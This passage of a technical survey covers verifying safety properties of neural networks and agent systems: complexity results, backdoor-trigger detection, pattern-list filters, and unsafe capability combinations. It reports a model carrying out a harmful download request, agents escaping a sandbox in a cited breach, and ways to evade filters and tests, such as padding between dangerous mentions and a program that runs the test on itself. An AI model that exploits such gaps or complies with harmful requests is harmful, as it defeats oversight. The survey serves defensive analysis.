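Clarkson and Schneider prove that a k-run property of a system is an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. To check monotonicity, a verifier builds two copies of the network, adds linear constraints that give both copies the same g and the second copy a larger d, and searches for a case in which the second score is lower. The short witnesses and proof trees described earlier then apply unchanged, but to a larger problem. Two copies of a collision-avoidance network from the ACAS Xu benchmark have 600 ReLU units, so a proof tree may have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ leaves instead of 2³⁰⁰.

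Comparing runs does not move the problem to a harder complexity class. One object can encode the pair (x, x′), so "for every x and every x′" counts as a single "for every", as Kang and Kim point out for the unbounded classes Σ1 and Π1. Wurm shows that checking non-interference, monotonicity or counterfactual fairness is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, as is checking a simple output bound.

The hardness proofs start from the clause-counting network, whose output M reaches m only if some assignment satisfies all m clauses. They add one unit, which outputs v = ReLU(M − (m − 1)). If the formula is unsatisfiable, v is 0 everywhere. Otherwise v takes both values 0 and 1. If every input is secret, non-interference means the output is constant, so v complies exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(v − t). This output falls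 as t rises whenever v is above 0, so the new network is monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Wurm does not discuss convexity, but the same v shows that deciding it is coNP-hard. A convex function that stays between 0 and 1 on all inputs must be constant, so v is convex exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For the continuous functions that ReLU networks compute, checking midpoints is enough, so a violation is a pair of inputs whose midpoint breaks a linear inequality. Deciding convexity is therefore coNP-complete too.

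### Pairs of nearby inputs

Global robustness is a two-run property. The plain version requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get the same label. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) observe in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Any network that assigns more than one label over a connected range of inputs therefore violates the plain version, so a witness gives the auditor no useful information.

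A pair counts as a violation only if the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs. Take a network with one input x and two outputs, wx and 0. Its confidence is the probability that the softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities, gives the preferred label, 1/(1 + e^(−w|x|)). Let ε be 0.1 and the confidence threshold 0.9. The inputs −0.04 and 0.05 are within ε of each other and get different labels. If w = 10, the confidence at 0.05 is only 0.62, and it cannot exceed 0.73 for any input within 0.1 of the boundary at 0, so the network complies. If w = 50, the confidence at 0.05 is 0.92, and the same pair is a witness of violation.

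Another version of global robustness limits how far the output may move between nearby inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, verify it by tracking the difference between the same unit's values in two copies of the network. If the inputs to a ReLU unit differ by Δ, its outputs differ by some amount between 0 and Δ. The verifier therefore splits on the sign of Δ instead of on whether the unit is active in each copy. It solved more of the 817 problems than versions that split on individual units did. The method is approximate, so a pair of inputs it reports may not be a real violation, and the auditor has to run the network on both to check.

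### A property that needs d + 2 runs

Suppose a classifier takes d numbers and answers 0 or 1, and the claim is that it follows a linear rule: there are weights w and a threshold θ for which the answer is 1 exactly when w·x > θ. We assume that the inputs come from a finite set, such as all the images a file format can represent.

With two inputs, the classic violation is XOR, which answers 1 on (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 on (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear rule answers 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To match XOR on the first two inputs, it would need w₂ > θ and w₁ > θ, so w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. To match on the other two, it would need 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2θ, which is a contradiction. All four runs are necessary, because any three of them are consistent with some linear rule.

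More inputs can require more runs. Label the following points in d dimensions:

- the origin gets 1;
- each of the d points with one coordinate equal to d + 1 and the others 0 gets 1;
- the point (1, 1, …, 1) gets 0.

The point (1, …, 1) is the average of the others. A linear rule that labels the others 1 must also label their average 1, so no linear rule fits all the points. If any one point is removed, some linear rule fits the rest. Without the origin, the coordinates of each point labelled 1 add up to d + 1, while those of (1, …, 1) add up to d. Without the point on axis i, every point labelled 1 has xᵢ = 0, while (1, …, 1) has xᵢ = 1. Without (1, …, 1), the rule "always 1" fits. Showing a violation by a classifier with ten inputs can therefore take 12 runs, because any 11 of them would be consistent with compliance.

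Showing a violation never takes more than d + 2 runs. *On Partitioning Colored Points* (Toda, 2010) states Kirchberger's theorem for a finite set of points in two colours. If a hyperplane can separate the colours in every group of d + 2 or fewer points, then a hyperplane can separate them in the whole set. *Topological Drawings meet Classical Theorems from Convex Geometry* (2020) includes the converse, which is immediate because a hyperplane that separates the colours in the whole set also separates them in every subset.

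The number d + 2 comes from the same counting argument that made single-input witnesses short. If no linear rule fits, some weighted average of the points labelled 1 equals some weighted average of the points labelled 0. The weights are non-negative and satisfy d + 2 linear equations, one for each coordinate and one for each group's total. Such a system has a corner solution with at most d + 2 nonzero weights, and the auditor needs only the points with those weights.

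The examples are minimal Radon partitions. Radon's theorem guarantees that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the sets of all weighted averages of each group's points) meet. *Youden's Demon is Sylvester's Problem* (2024) proves that the split is unique if the points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 lie on one hyperplane. *Support vector machines and Radon's theorem* (2020) connects the theorem to linear classifiers. Only two of the 4,096 ways to label 12 such points in ten dimensions refute a linear rule, so an auditor who chooses the inputs before seeing any answers is unlikely to find 12 that refute the rule.

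For a fixed d, this is a (d + 2)-run property, but no single k covers classifiers of every size. The witness is still short. For 784-pixel images, it contains at most 786 of them (about 616,000 numbers) and one weight per image. The checker runs the classifier on each image and compares two weighted averages.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor's witness can be a few pixels, but it is hard to check. Wurm defines a trigger as a setting of chosen input variables that forces a target label whatever values the other variables take. So the claim "this network has a trigger" means that there is a setting such that every input containing it gets the target label j.

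For example, suppose a network has a patch input t and another input x between 0 and 1, and gives label 1 the score x and label 2 the score 2t. Someone claims that t = 0.4 is a trigger for label 2, meaning that the network outputs label 2 for every x. It does so at x = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, because 0.8 is larger than x. At x = 0.9 it outputs label 1, and this one run disproves the claim. The setting t = 1 is a trigger, because 2 is larger than every x up to 1. Proving this requires that argument, since no finite list of runs covers every x.

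When the patch values come from a finite list, Wurm proves that deciding whether a trigger exists is Σ2-complete. A question is in Σ2 if every "yes" has a short certificate whose correctness is a coNP claim, a claim that some quick test passes in every case. (All lengths here are polynomial, unlike in the Σ1 and Π1 of computability theory.) Σ2 contains both NP and coNP, and a Σ2-complete question is as hard as any in the class. If every trigger had a short certificate that could be checked quickly, Σ2 would equal NP, so NP would equal coNP.

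The proof uses the clause-counting network again. The patch sets some of the formula's variables, and the network outputs the target label whenever M is below m − 1/2. If the formula is "(p or q) and (p or not q)" and the patch sets p, the trigger p = 0 works because it leaves "q and not q", which no value of q satisfies. Confirming that a trigger works in such a network means proving that a formula is unsatisfiable, and that proof may be very long.

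Detection tools such as Neural Cleanse search over candidate triggers and test each one. Wurm shows that no method can replace this search with polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which theorists consider unlikely. Wurm's definition of a backdoor is broader than usual because it does not require the network to behave normally without the trigger, so a network that gives the same answer to every input counts as backdoored.

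It is not known whether detection stays Σ2-hard when patch values can be any real numbers. The clause-counting construction fails in that case because an input of exactly 1/2 gives both a literal and its negation the value 0. With the formula "u or not u", which is always true, the input 1/2 gives M = 0 and looks like a trigger, although neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. Wurm suggests that this may explain why tools that search over continuous values report triggers that nobody planted. The explanation seems weaker for ordinary images, whose pixels have 256 levels. The level 128/255 is so close to 1/2 that each literal's value is below 0.004, so M stays far below the limit of 1/2 and the pixel value is a real trigger under Wurm's definition.

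A weaker definition makes triggers easy to check. In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues fix a finite set of test images that the network classifies correctly, and call the network poisoned if some patch sends all but at most a stated number of them to one label. A witness is a patch and a label, which the checker tests by running the network once per test image. To find a witness, their algorithm picks an image, a patch position and a label, uses a verifier such as Marabou to search for pixel values that produce that label, and tries the patch on the other images.

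The experiments with handwritten digits used 16 test images and allowed 15 misses, so a patch needed to work on only one image, which an ordinary adversarial patch can do. Later tests of four of the patches on many more images gave better evidence. Each patch produced the target label on about 95% to 97% of the images in the network it came from, and on 40% to 81% in two larger networks trained on the same poisoned data.

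The weaker definition covers only the chosen images, so the auditor should choose them before the supplier proposes a patch. The patch might still fail on other images, which is acceptable for most purposes because an attacker does not need a trigger that always works.

### Faults in the weights

In analogue hardware, a stored weight may drift from its intended value. The safety claim is then that no combination of weights within the tolerance produces a bad output on any permitted input. As with units that square their input, the difficulty is writing down a witness.

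Suppose a network stores a weight θ once and uses it in two successive layers, so that the input 1 gives the output θ². If the intended value of θ is 1.4 and the tolerance is 0.1, the only fault that gives an output of exactly 2 is θ = √2. The supplier could write this as "the positive solution of θ² = 2", but nobody knows a way to describe such solutions that is always short and quick to check.

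Deciding whether such a fault exists is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm's proof builds networks whose weights must satisfy equations of the forms a + b = c and a × b = 1, which can encode any such system. If the weights are fixed and the units have no activation function, the safety question is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. With drifting weights, the question stays ∃ℝ-complete even when each weight may move only by an amount that shrinks as the network grows, so using devices that drift less does not make the worst case easy.

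Wurm also warns against adding the weights as variables to a standard verifier's equations, because no polynomial-size reformulation can turn the resulting problem back into a linear one with whole-number variables unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

The proof needs a weight that the network uses in two places, as convolutional networks do. The complexity is open for networks that use each weight once, and for faults in a single weight. The result matters less for digital hardware, where flipping a bit in a 32-bit weight gives another 32-bit number, so the witness is short.

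### Rates and probabilities

Some claims are about how often something happens. For example, a group fairness rule might require the approval rates of two groups to differ by at most five percentage points. Suppose an auditor sees ten approvals out of ten in one group and none out of ten in the other. If 90 of the next 190 applicants in the first group and 100 of the next 190 in the second were approved, the rates would both be 50%. So, as with mean response time, the runs seen so far do not refute a claim about the whole population.

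If the population is a fixed list of 400 people, running the network on all of them gives the exact rate. If it is every combination of 40 yes/no features, there are about 1.1 trillion possible applicants, and the exact rate depends on a count over all of them. The class #P contains the problems of counting how many certificates exist, while NP contains the problems of deciding whether there is one. When all inputs are 0 or 1, counting can be as hard as any problem in #P, because the clause-counting network outputs m exactly on the satisfying assignments. Wurm expects counting versions of the simpler properties to be #P-complete for ReLU networks but has not proved it. In practice, auditors estimate rates from random samples, which gives a statistical certificate instead of an exact one.

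Privacy can be a claim about pairs of runs or about probabilities. Wurm asks whether an output determines the input that produced it, and two runs can show that it does not. In the earlier network with units a, b and c, the inputs x = −1 and x = 0 both give c = 0, so someone who sees c = 0 cannot be certain which input produced it. This is a weak kind of privacy, because if nearly everyone in the data has x = −1, the observer can still guess correctly most of the time.

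Differential privacy requires that changing one person's record multiply the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. Suppose a survey program reports a person's true yes/no answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" report is three times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no. The program therefore violates the requirement for ε = 1, which allows a ratio of at most about 2.72. No single run shows the violation, because either true answer can produce either report.

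A witness here consists of two datasets, a set of outputs and the two probabilities. For the survey program, the checker reads the probabilities from the code. For a program that makes thousands of random choices, such as one that trains a neural network, computing the probabilities exactly may require adding up exponentially many cases.

### Witnesses and their cost

The table covers ReLU networks with exact arithmetic, except in the first row. The last column gives the complexity of deciding whether the system violates the property. Where that problem is NP-complete, deciding whether the system complies is coNP-complete.

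| Property | Witness of violation | Cost of checking | Complexity of deciding violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request is eventually answered | No finite run | Not possible from runs alone | Undecidable for arbitrary programs |
| Output bound | One input | One run | NP-complete |
| Monotonicity | Two inputs, one larger in the chosen coordinate | Two runs | NP-complete |
| Counterfactual fairness | An input and its copy with the protected value changed | Two runs | NP-complete |
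| Non-interference | Two inputs with the same public part | Two runs | NP-complete |
| Convexity | Two inputs and their midpoint | Three runs | NP-complete |
| Linear rule on d inputs (finite input set) | At most d + 2 inputs, with weights | At most d + 2 runs and two averages | In NP |
| No trigger, with patch values from a finite list | A trigger and a proof that it works on every input | The proof may be very long | Σ2-complete |
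| No trigger that works on most of a fixed test set | A patch and a label | One run per test image | In NP |
| Safety when weights can drift | An input and altered weights | One run, if the weights have a finite description | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Similar approval rates in two groups | The two exact rates | Counting over the whole population | Expected to be as hard as #P, not proved in general |
| Differential privacy | Two datasets, a set of outputs and two probabilities | Computing the two probabilities | Involves counting random choices |

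## Whether a fixed list of patterns can capture unsafety

Many safety tools reject any item that contains a pattern on a list, such as a content filter's list of banned phrases or a virus scanner's list of suspicious code fragments. If no safe item contains a listed pattern, the matching pattern is a short witness of violation.

Every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite run, but a finite list of patterns may still miss some, because there may be infinitely many violations and different ones may need different witnesses. Suppose a program must never issue the same serial number twice. Two lines of its log are enough to show any violation, but the list of bad pairs ("1 and 1", "2 and 2", and so on) is infinite. A finite list can cover them all only if a pattern can express "any number, twice".

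A list is exact if every unsafe item contains at least one of the list's patterns and no safe item contains any. Whether a finite exact list exists depends on what the items are and on what it means for one item to contain another.

### When a finite exact list exists

An exact list can exist only if unsafety persists, meaning that anything containing an unsafe item is also unsafe. An unsafe item contains some pattern on the list, so anything that contains the item also contains that pattern.

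Now suppose that unsafety does persist and that items cannot shrink forever. Removing parts from an unsafe item for as long as the remainder is unsafe then leaves a minimal unsafe item. Every unsafe item contains one of these and no safe item does, so the list of all minimal unsafe items is exact. No item on the list contains another, so the list is finite if there is no infinite set of items in which none contains another. Mathematicians call an ordering a well-quasi-order if it has no such infinite set and its items cannot shrink forever.

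If an ordering has an infinite set of mutually incomparable items, some persistent properties have no finite exact list. For example, if an item is unsafe exactly when it contains a member of that set, each member is a minimal unsafe item, and an exact list has to include every minimal unsafe item.

In 1913 Leonard Dickson proved a result, now called Dickson's lemma, about lists of k counts, such as the number of agents in each of k roles. One list contains another if none of its counts is smaller, and two lists are incomparable if neither contains the other. The lemma is that any set of mutually incomparable lists is finite. With two counts, suppose such a set includes (3, 4). Every other member must have a first count below 3 or a second count below 4, because otherwise it would contain (3, 4). No two members can share a first count or a second count, because one would then contain the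 other. So there are at most 3 + 4 = 7 other members. With k counts, fixing one count leaves a set of the same kind with k − 1 counts, and the argument repeats.

Suppose, for example, that a team of software agents can include idle agents, readers that know a secret and senders that have internet access. An idle agent can become a reader or a sender at any time, and a reader and a sender together can leak the secret. To find the minimal unsafe teams, we can work backwards from the leak. A reader and a sender can leak the secret in one step. An idle agent can take the place of either, and two idle agents can take the places of both. Going back further gives nothing new, so the minimal unsafe teams are:

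- a reader and a sender;
- a reader and an idle agent;
- a sender and an idle agent;
- two idle agents.

A team of any size is unsafe exactly when it contains one of these four patterns, so a team of 1,000 readers, which contains none, is safe. Dickson's lemma guarantees that a backward search like this ends, as long as adding an agent never prevents a step. If a team can include a supervisor that blocks leaks, adding the supervisor makes an unsafe team safe, so no exact list exists.

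### Combinations of capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models a system as a set of capabilities with rules for combining them. Under each rule, a system that has every capability in a certain set also has another one. For example, a system that can optimise prices and check visas might also be able to book a flight. Applying the rules to the system's initial capabilities until nothing new appears gives everything it can do. The system is safe if this includes no forbidden capability.

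Two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. Suppose the only rule is that a system able to both read private files and send data over the internet can leak the files. A component that can only read files is safe, and so is one that can only send data, but a system that contains both is not. Certifying each component separately therefore does not certify the whole system. This problem can arise only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule has a single condition, the whole system can do only things that some component could do alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, and presents the formal treatment for AI agents as the contribution.

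In this model, no rule takes a capability away, so adding capabilities to an unsafe set leaves it unsafe. The list of minimal unsafe sets is therefore exact, meaning that a set is unsafe if and only if it contains one of them. Spera uses Dickson's lemma to show that the list is finite, but the lemma isn't needed because n capabilities have only 2ⁿ subsets. The practical concern is how long the list can be.

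No minimal unsafe set contains another, so by Sperner's theorem a system with 20 capabilities has at most C(20, 10) = 184,756 of them. It reaches this maximum if any ten capabilities are enough to cause harm but no nine are. More generally, call a set of capabilities a key if the rules produce all the other capabilities from it. *Hypergraph Horn functions* (2023) notes that any family of sets in which none contains another can be the full list of minimal keys for some set of rules. If we add rules by which each forbidden capability produces every other capability, the unsafe sets are exactly the keys, so the same fact applies to minimal unsafe sets.

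The list of minimal unsafe sets can be long even when the list of rules is short. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and each step has its own two tools, either of which is enough. Twenty-one rules describe the attack, two for each step and one that combines the steps. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets of tools, one for each way to choose a tool for every step. The case with 184,756 sets needs only about 200 rules, which count how many of the 20 capabilities the system has.

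Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, and repeats the claim in *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026). The claim appears to be wrong. Spera's own algorithm takes time proportional to the total length of the rules to find everything a set can reach. A set of b capabilities can be tested by running the algorithm on the set itself and on each of the b sets made by removing one capability. If the problem were coNP-complete, this fast test would make P equal NP. The published proof relies on the hardness of recognising a minimal transversal, which is a set that touches every group in a family but would miss at least one if any member were removed. That problem can also be solved quickly, by checking the effect of removing each member in turn.

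Other tasks are hard. Printing the whole list can take exponential time because the list can be exponentially long. *Unique key Horn functions* (Bérczi, Boros and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that lists the minimal keys with only a polynomial delay between one key and the next. It also shows that finding the smallest key is at least as hard as a known network problem: finding the fewest people who must adopt something at the start for it to spread to everyone, when each person adopts it once enough of their neighbours have. An auditor who wants to find the smallest dangerous combination of capabilities faces the same difficulty.

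An auditor who has the rules can apply them directly to each new system, rather than computing the list of minimal unsafe sets once and comparing each system with it, as Spera suggests. In the any-ten-of-20 case, this means processing about 200 rules instead of up to 184,756 patterns. A list is more useful when nobody has written down the rules and the auditor has only a record of combinations that went wrong.

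### Unsafe combinations in agent systems

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested whether such combinations arise without an attacker. An agent's harness is the software around the language model, including memory, prompts, skills and tools. Some agents update their own harness as they work. In one example, a prompt update adds Bob to a group that is allowed to use the stored bank accounts, and a memory update adds an account. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

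The experiments used Qwen3-32B and harness updates produced by four existing methods. For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran the original harness, each update alone and both together. They counted a pair only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was safe and kept the agent useful. For triples, they required the original harness, all three single updates and all three pairs to pass.

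| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe pairs | Eligible triples | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 138 | 15 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 578 | 3 |

The 18 unsafe triples suggest that a list of dangerous pairs isn't enough. The evidence isn't conclusive for every triple, because a pair that behaved well in its tests might still fail on another request. The rates also vary from 0.5% to 11% of eligible triples, which is too much to predict how often such failures occur in deployed agents.

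Testing every combination of stored states soon becomes impractical. If each of three components has 100 states, there are 1,030,000 combinations of states from two or three different components, and adding one state creates 10,200 more. Zhang and colleagues keep a growing list of combinations that might interact, and check an entry only when an agent is about to act on all of its parts. In their experiments, this monitor checked 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions, and the failure rate was at most 1.27%.

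A short list can also raise many false alarms. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) profiled 1,520 add-on skills for agents from a public registry, listing up to eight capabilities for each. They used ten forbidden patterns, such as reading files together with sending data out. Individually, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden pattern, but 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs formed from those 651 did.

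Wang and colleagues then examined 200 matches, 20 for each pattern. Two language models assessed each match, and a person made the final decision. After adjusting for how common each pattern is, they estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. Some false alarms came from errors in the profiles, because the scanner assigns capabilities by searching a skill's code and description for telltale phrases. In others, the skills did have the capabilities, but the context made the combination harmless. The sample contained only flagged pairs, so it can't be used to estimate how many risky pairs the ten patterns missed.

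The same study also tested whether models would carry out a harmful request to download and run a program. When asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least started the download in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate control, Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. Compliance was highest, at 17 of 18 trials, with no skills installed. Adding a skill never removes a capability, but it can change what the model does. An unsafe agent therefore stays unsafe as skills are added if "unsafe" means that it *can* cause harm, but may not if "unsafe" means that it *does*.

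### Forbidden passages in text

Suppose texts contain only the letters a and b, and a text is unsafe if it has two or more a's. The letter a could stand for any mention of a dangerous ingredient, and b for any other word. If a filter looks for forbidden passages, meaning unbroken stretches of text, the minimal unsafe texts are aa, aba, abba and so on, written abⁿa, where n is the number of b's. None contains another, because the only passage of abⁿa that includes both a's is the whole text.

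No finite list of passages is exact for this property. For any finite list, let n be larger than the length of its longest pattern. If the list catches abⁿa, the matching pattern is too short to include both a's, so the pattern is itself a safe text that the list rejects. Otherwise, the list misses abⁿa, which is unsafe. An attacker can exploit this by putting more filler between the two mentions than any pattern allows for.

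A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting any number of its letters, so the remaining letters need not have been adjacent. If the filter looks for forbidden subsequences instead, the single pattern aa is exact. Higman's lemma, which Graham Higman proved in 1952, states that any infinite set of texts over a finite alphabet contains two distinct texts, one of which is a subsequence of the other. It follows that a finite list of forbidden subsequences can exactly capture any property that a text keeps no matter where letters are inserted.

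An infinite sequence of texts is bad if no text in it is a subsequence of a later one. Suppose, for contradiction, that a bad sequence exists. We build one by choosing the shortest text that can start a bad sequence, then the shortest that can come second after it, and so on. None of these texts is empty, because the empty text is a subsequence of every text. The alphabet is finite, so infinitely many of the texts start with the same letter, say a. We form a new sequence by taking the texts that come before the first of these, then adding these texts with their initial a removed. The first text that differs from the original sequence is shorter than the one it replaces, so the new sequence cannot be bad, because we chose the shortest possible text at each step. Some text in it is therefore a subsequence of a later one. Putting back any removed a's preserves this relation, so the original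 sequence is not bad either, which is a contradiction.

A finite list of patterns may exist even when no general algorithm can find it. Take any computer program M with no input, and call a text unsafe if M stops within as many steps as the text has letters. Anyone can check a text by running M for that many steps. Adding letters to an unsafe text leaves it unsafe, so a finite exact list exists. The list is empty if M never stops, and it contains every text of N letters if M stops after N steps. An algorithm that produced the right list for every M would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

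The more serious problem for real filters is that unsafe text can become harmless when more text is added around it. "Delete all the backups" is a dangerous instruction to give an agent, but "Never delete all the backups" is a sensible one that contains the dangerous text word for word. A news report or training manual may also quote a dangerous instruction harmlessly. Any list that catches the instruction must include a pattern that occurs in it, and that pattern also occurs in every text that contains the instruction. So the list rejects the harmless texts too, whether its patterns are passages or subsequences.

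Subsequences also cause many more false alarms than passages. With words in place of letters, the pattern "delete, all, backups" matches "Delete the draft once all staff have checked their backups". Almost any long document contains such patterns by chance.

Richer patterns can avoid some of these errors. The standard regular expression "an a, then any number of b's, then an a" is exact for the property with two a's. A pattern could also require that "never" does not come before "delete". This raises the question of whether some kind of pattern is always rich enough.

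### Programs

No fixed list of patterns can capture unsafety in programs if a computer can always finish checking whether a pattern matches. The proof starts from the fact that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

Kang and Kim derive this fact from the halting problem. Let Q be any unsafe program. For any program M, one can build a new program that first simulates M and then, if M stops, runs Q. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so a procedure that correctly identified every unsafe program would solve the halting problem. The argument works only if simulating M causes no violation and does not prevent Q's later violation.

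For example, a program might check each even number above 2 in turn and delete the user's files if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. The conjecture dates from the 18th century, and mathematicians have still not settled it.

Kang and Kim also consider whether a good enough AI system could overcome this limit. In their model, a proposer generates inputs that might make a program misbehave, and a verifier tests each one. The search returns "unsafe" if an input causes a violation and "no violation found" if it uses up its budget. The proposer can be any algorithm that always gives an answer, including a model trained on every known exploit. Kang and Kim prove that an "unsafe" result is always correct, but that any such search returns "no violation found" for infinitely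 many unsafe programs.

Their proof also works for lists. Suppose a finite list of patterns has no false alarms and misses only finitely many unsafe programs. Add the missed programs to the list by name. The new list identifies every unsafe program and no safe one, so it solves a problem that no procedure can solve. Therefore:

- every list without false alarms misses infinitely many unsafe programs;
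- every list that catches all unsafe programs wrongly rejects infinitely many safe ones.

The same is true if the "list" is a neural network that classifies programs, because the proof assumes only that the test always finishes. However many times the owner adds a pattern for a new attack, the list will still miss infinitely many unsafe programs.

An attacker can write a program that a given test gets wrong. The program contains a copy of the test and runs it on its own code. If the test rejects the program, the program does nothing, so the rejection is a false alarm. If the test accepts the program, it runs Q, so the test has missed an unsafe program. A test without false alarms must therefore miss this one. Fred Cohen used this trick in the 1980s to argue that no program can detect all computer viruses. The trick is harder to use if the developer keeps the test secret, because the program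 has to be able to run the test.

However, the infinitely many programs that a list misses may be a minority, and may include none that anyone would write. The list could still catch every attack that anyone launches. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but how well a particular list works in practice is an empirical question.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a practical example, because the agents escaped along a path no test had covered. The theorem does not explain why the testers missed that path, and a better list of tests might have included it.

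A developer can list the actions that a program may take and block everything else, instead of listing bad programs. A sandbox, an isolated environment with a monitor, works this way. Kang and Kim point out that the monitor protects only if every way out passes through it. If there are finitely many ways out and someone has listed them all, an auditor can check each one. The remaining risk is that the list does not match the real system. A list of permitted actions will also block some harmless programs, but the developer can choose to accept that.

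### Finite machines and finite lists

The halting problem does not strictly apply to real machines, because their memory is limited. For programs up to a given size on a given machine, a finite exact list always exists, because it can name every unsafe program. The question is then how long the list must be, as with the list of minimal unsafe sets.

A similar result holds for finite systems. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time test without false alarms misses infinitely many ReLU networks that violate linear input-output properties. This is because deciding whether a ReLU network violates a linear input-output property is NP-complete. If such a test missed only finitely many violating networks, adding a list of them to the test would make it exact and still polynomial-time, so P would equal NP.

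Even if the auditor used a different list for each network size n, the lists probably could not all be exact while having a number of patterns polynomial in n, each quick to check. If they could, then by a 1980 theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which is unlikely. Like the earlier hardness results, this concerns only the worst case.

Gumbau Mezquita answers the finite-machine objection differently, with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. The theorem covers claims in first-order logic, which can describe a grid showing each step of a computation. For any program M, one can write a sentence that is true of some finite grid exactly when M stops. No procedure can therefore list all the sentences that are true of every finite structure, so no proof system can prove all of them. This would matter to an auditor who needed a guarantee for hardware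 of every possible size, but not to one who has a single machine or knows the largest size that anyone will use.

### Two claims of unverifiability

Some authors argue that AI safety has a deeper limit than these. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single interactions, each made up of an input, the system's output and a policy the output should follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

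Hasan proves that, for any sound theory and any large enough number n, the theory cannot prove a statement of the form "this interaction complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n". If it could, a short program could search through the theory's proofs, stop at the first such statement and print the interaction. That program would need only a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to write down n, so the interaction's complexity would be far less than n, which contradicts the statement. This is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 argument with the policy added.

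Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity does not follow, because a verifier can prove that an interaction complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose the policy is that a car must brake if its sensors detect an obstacle within 30 metres. The sensor data may be as complex as a million coin tosses, but the verifier can still compute the distance and check whether the car braked. The theorem limits proofs of complexity, not proofs of compliance, so it holds even for a policy that every interaction satisfies, where certifying compliance is trivial.

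The conclusion is correct if the policy is undecidable. Suppose the system outputs a program and the policy requires that program to be safe. If every safe program had a proof of its safety, an auditor could search for a proof and a violation at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed. This would decide which programs are safe, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable, however simple the interaction is.

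Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible, but it works only where such proofs exist, and the conclusion Hasan draws from the theorem would rule many of them out.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modifying systems has a firmer basis, although the published version does not cover ordinary safety properties. Gumbau Mezquita considers an update rule that turns each program into its successor, and concludes that no algorithm can decide for every program whether a property survives the update. The theorem assumes that a program that never outputs anything violates the property. This holds for the paper's example, "always gives an answer", but not for "never reveals the password", because a silent program reveals nothing.

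The conclusion can still be proved for "never reveals the password". Suppose an update rule makes a program reveal the password as soon as it has answered its first question. For any program M, consider a program that simulates M when it receives a question and then answers "hello". This program never reveals the password, whether or not M stops, but the updated version reveals it if and only if M stops. So even if an auditor knows that the current program is safe, no general algorithm can determine whether the updated one will be. The published proof does not establish this for programs already known to comply, because it compares a compliant program with a silent one, which is non-compliant under the paper's assumption.

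The update rule in this argument is obviously malicious, and an auditor who read it could reject it. Despite this result, an auditor may still be able to prove that a particular update is safe, for example by finding an invariant, a condition that every step of the program preserves.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that an evolving system can fool any verifier that approves it for passing tests on a finite set of inputs. This familiar limit of testing does not apply to a verifier that reads the system's code or weights, as the checker of a proof tree does.

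## When compliance also has a short proof

A proof that a system complies may take only a few lines, even if the system runs forever and so has infinitely many cases. The enormous proofs described earlier came from networks chosen to be hard, or from proof rules that don't use the reason the system is safe. Someone who knows that reason can sometimes write a much shorter proof.

### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start, that every step of the system preserves, and that rules out the bad event. If a system has one, the bad event never happens, however long the system runs.

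Suppose a train is d metres from a barrier and its speed is v metres per second. Once a second, a controller raises v by 1, keeps it, or lowers it by 1, and the train then moves v metres at the new speed. The bad event is that d falls below 0. The controller follows these rules:

- speed up if d ≥ (v + 1)(v + 2)/2;
- otherwise keep the speed if d ≥ v(v + 1)/2;
- otherwise brake.

The condition d ≥ 0 is not an invariant. A train with d = 3 and v = 5 satisfies it, but even if the controller brakes, the train moves 4 metres and passes the barrier. The train never gets into that state, so the invariant has to exclude it. A train that brakes every second from speed v travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres before it stops, which suggests the invariant d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. The proof has one line for each action:

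- Speeding up leaves at least (v + 1)(v + 2)/2 − (v + 1) = v(v + 1)/2 metres, the limit for speed v + 1.
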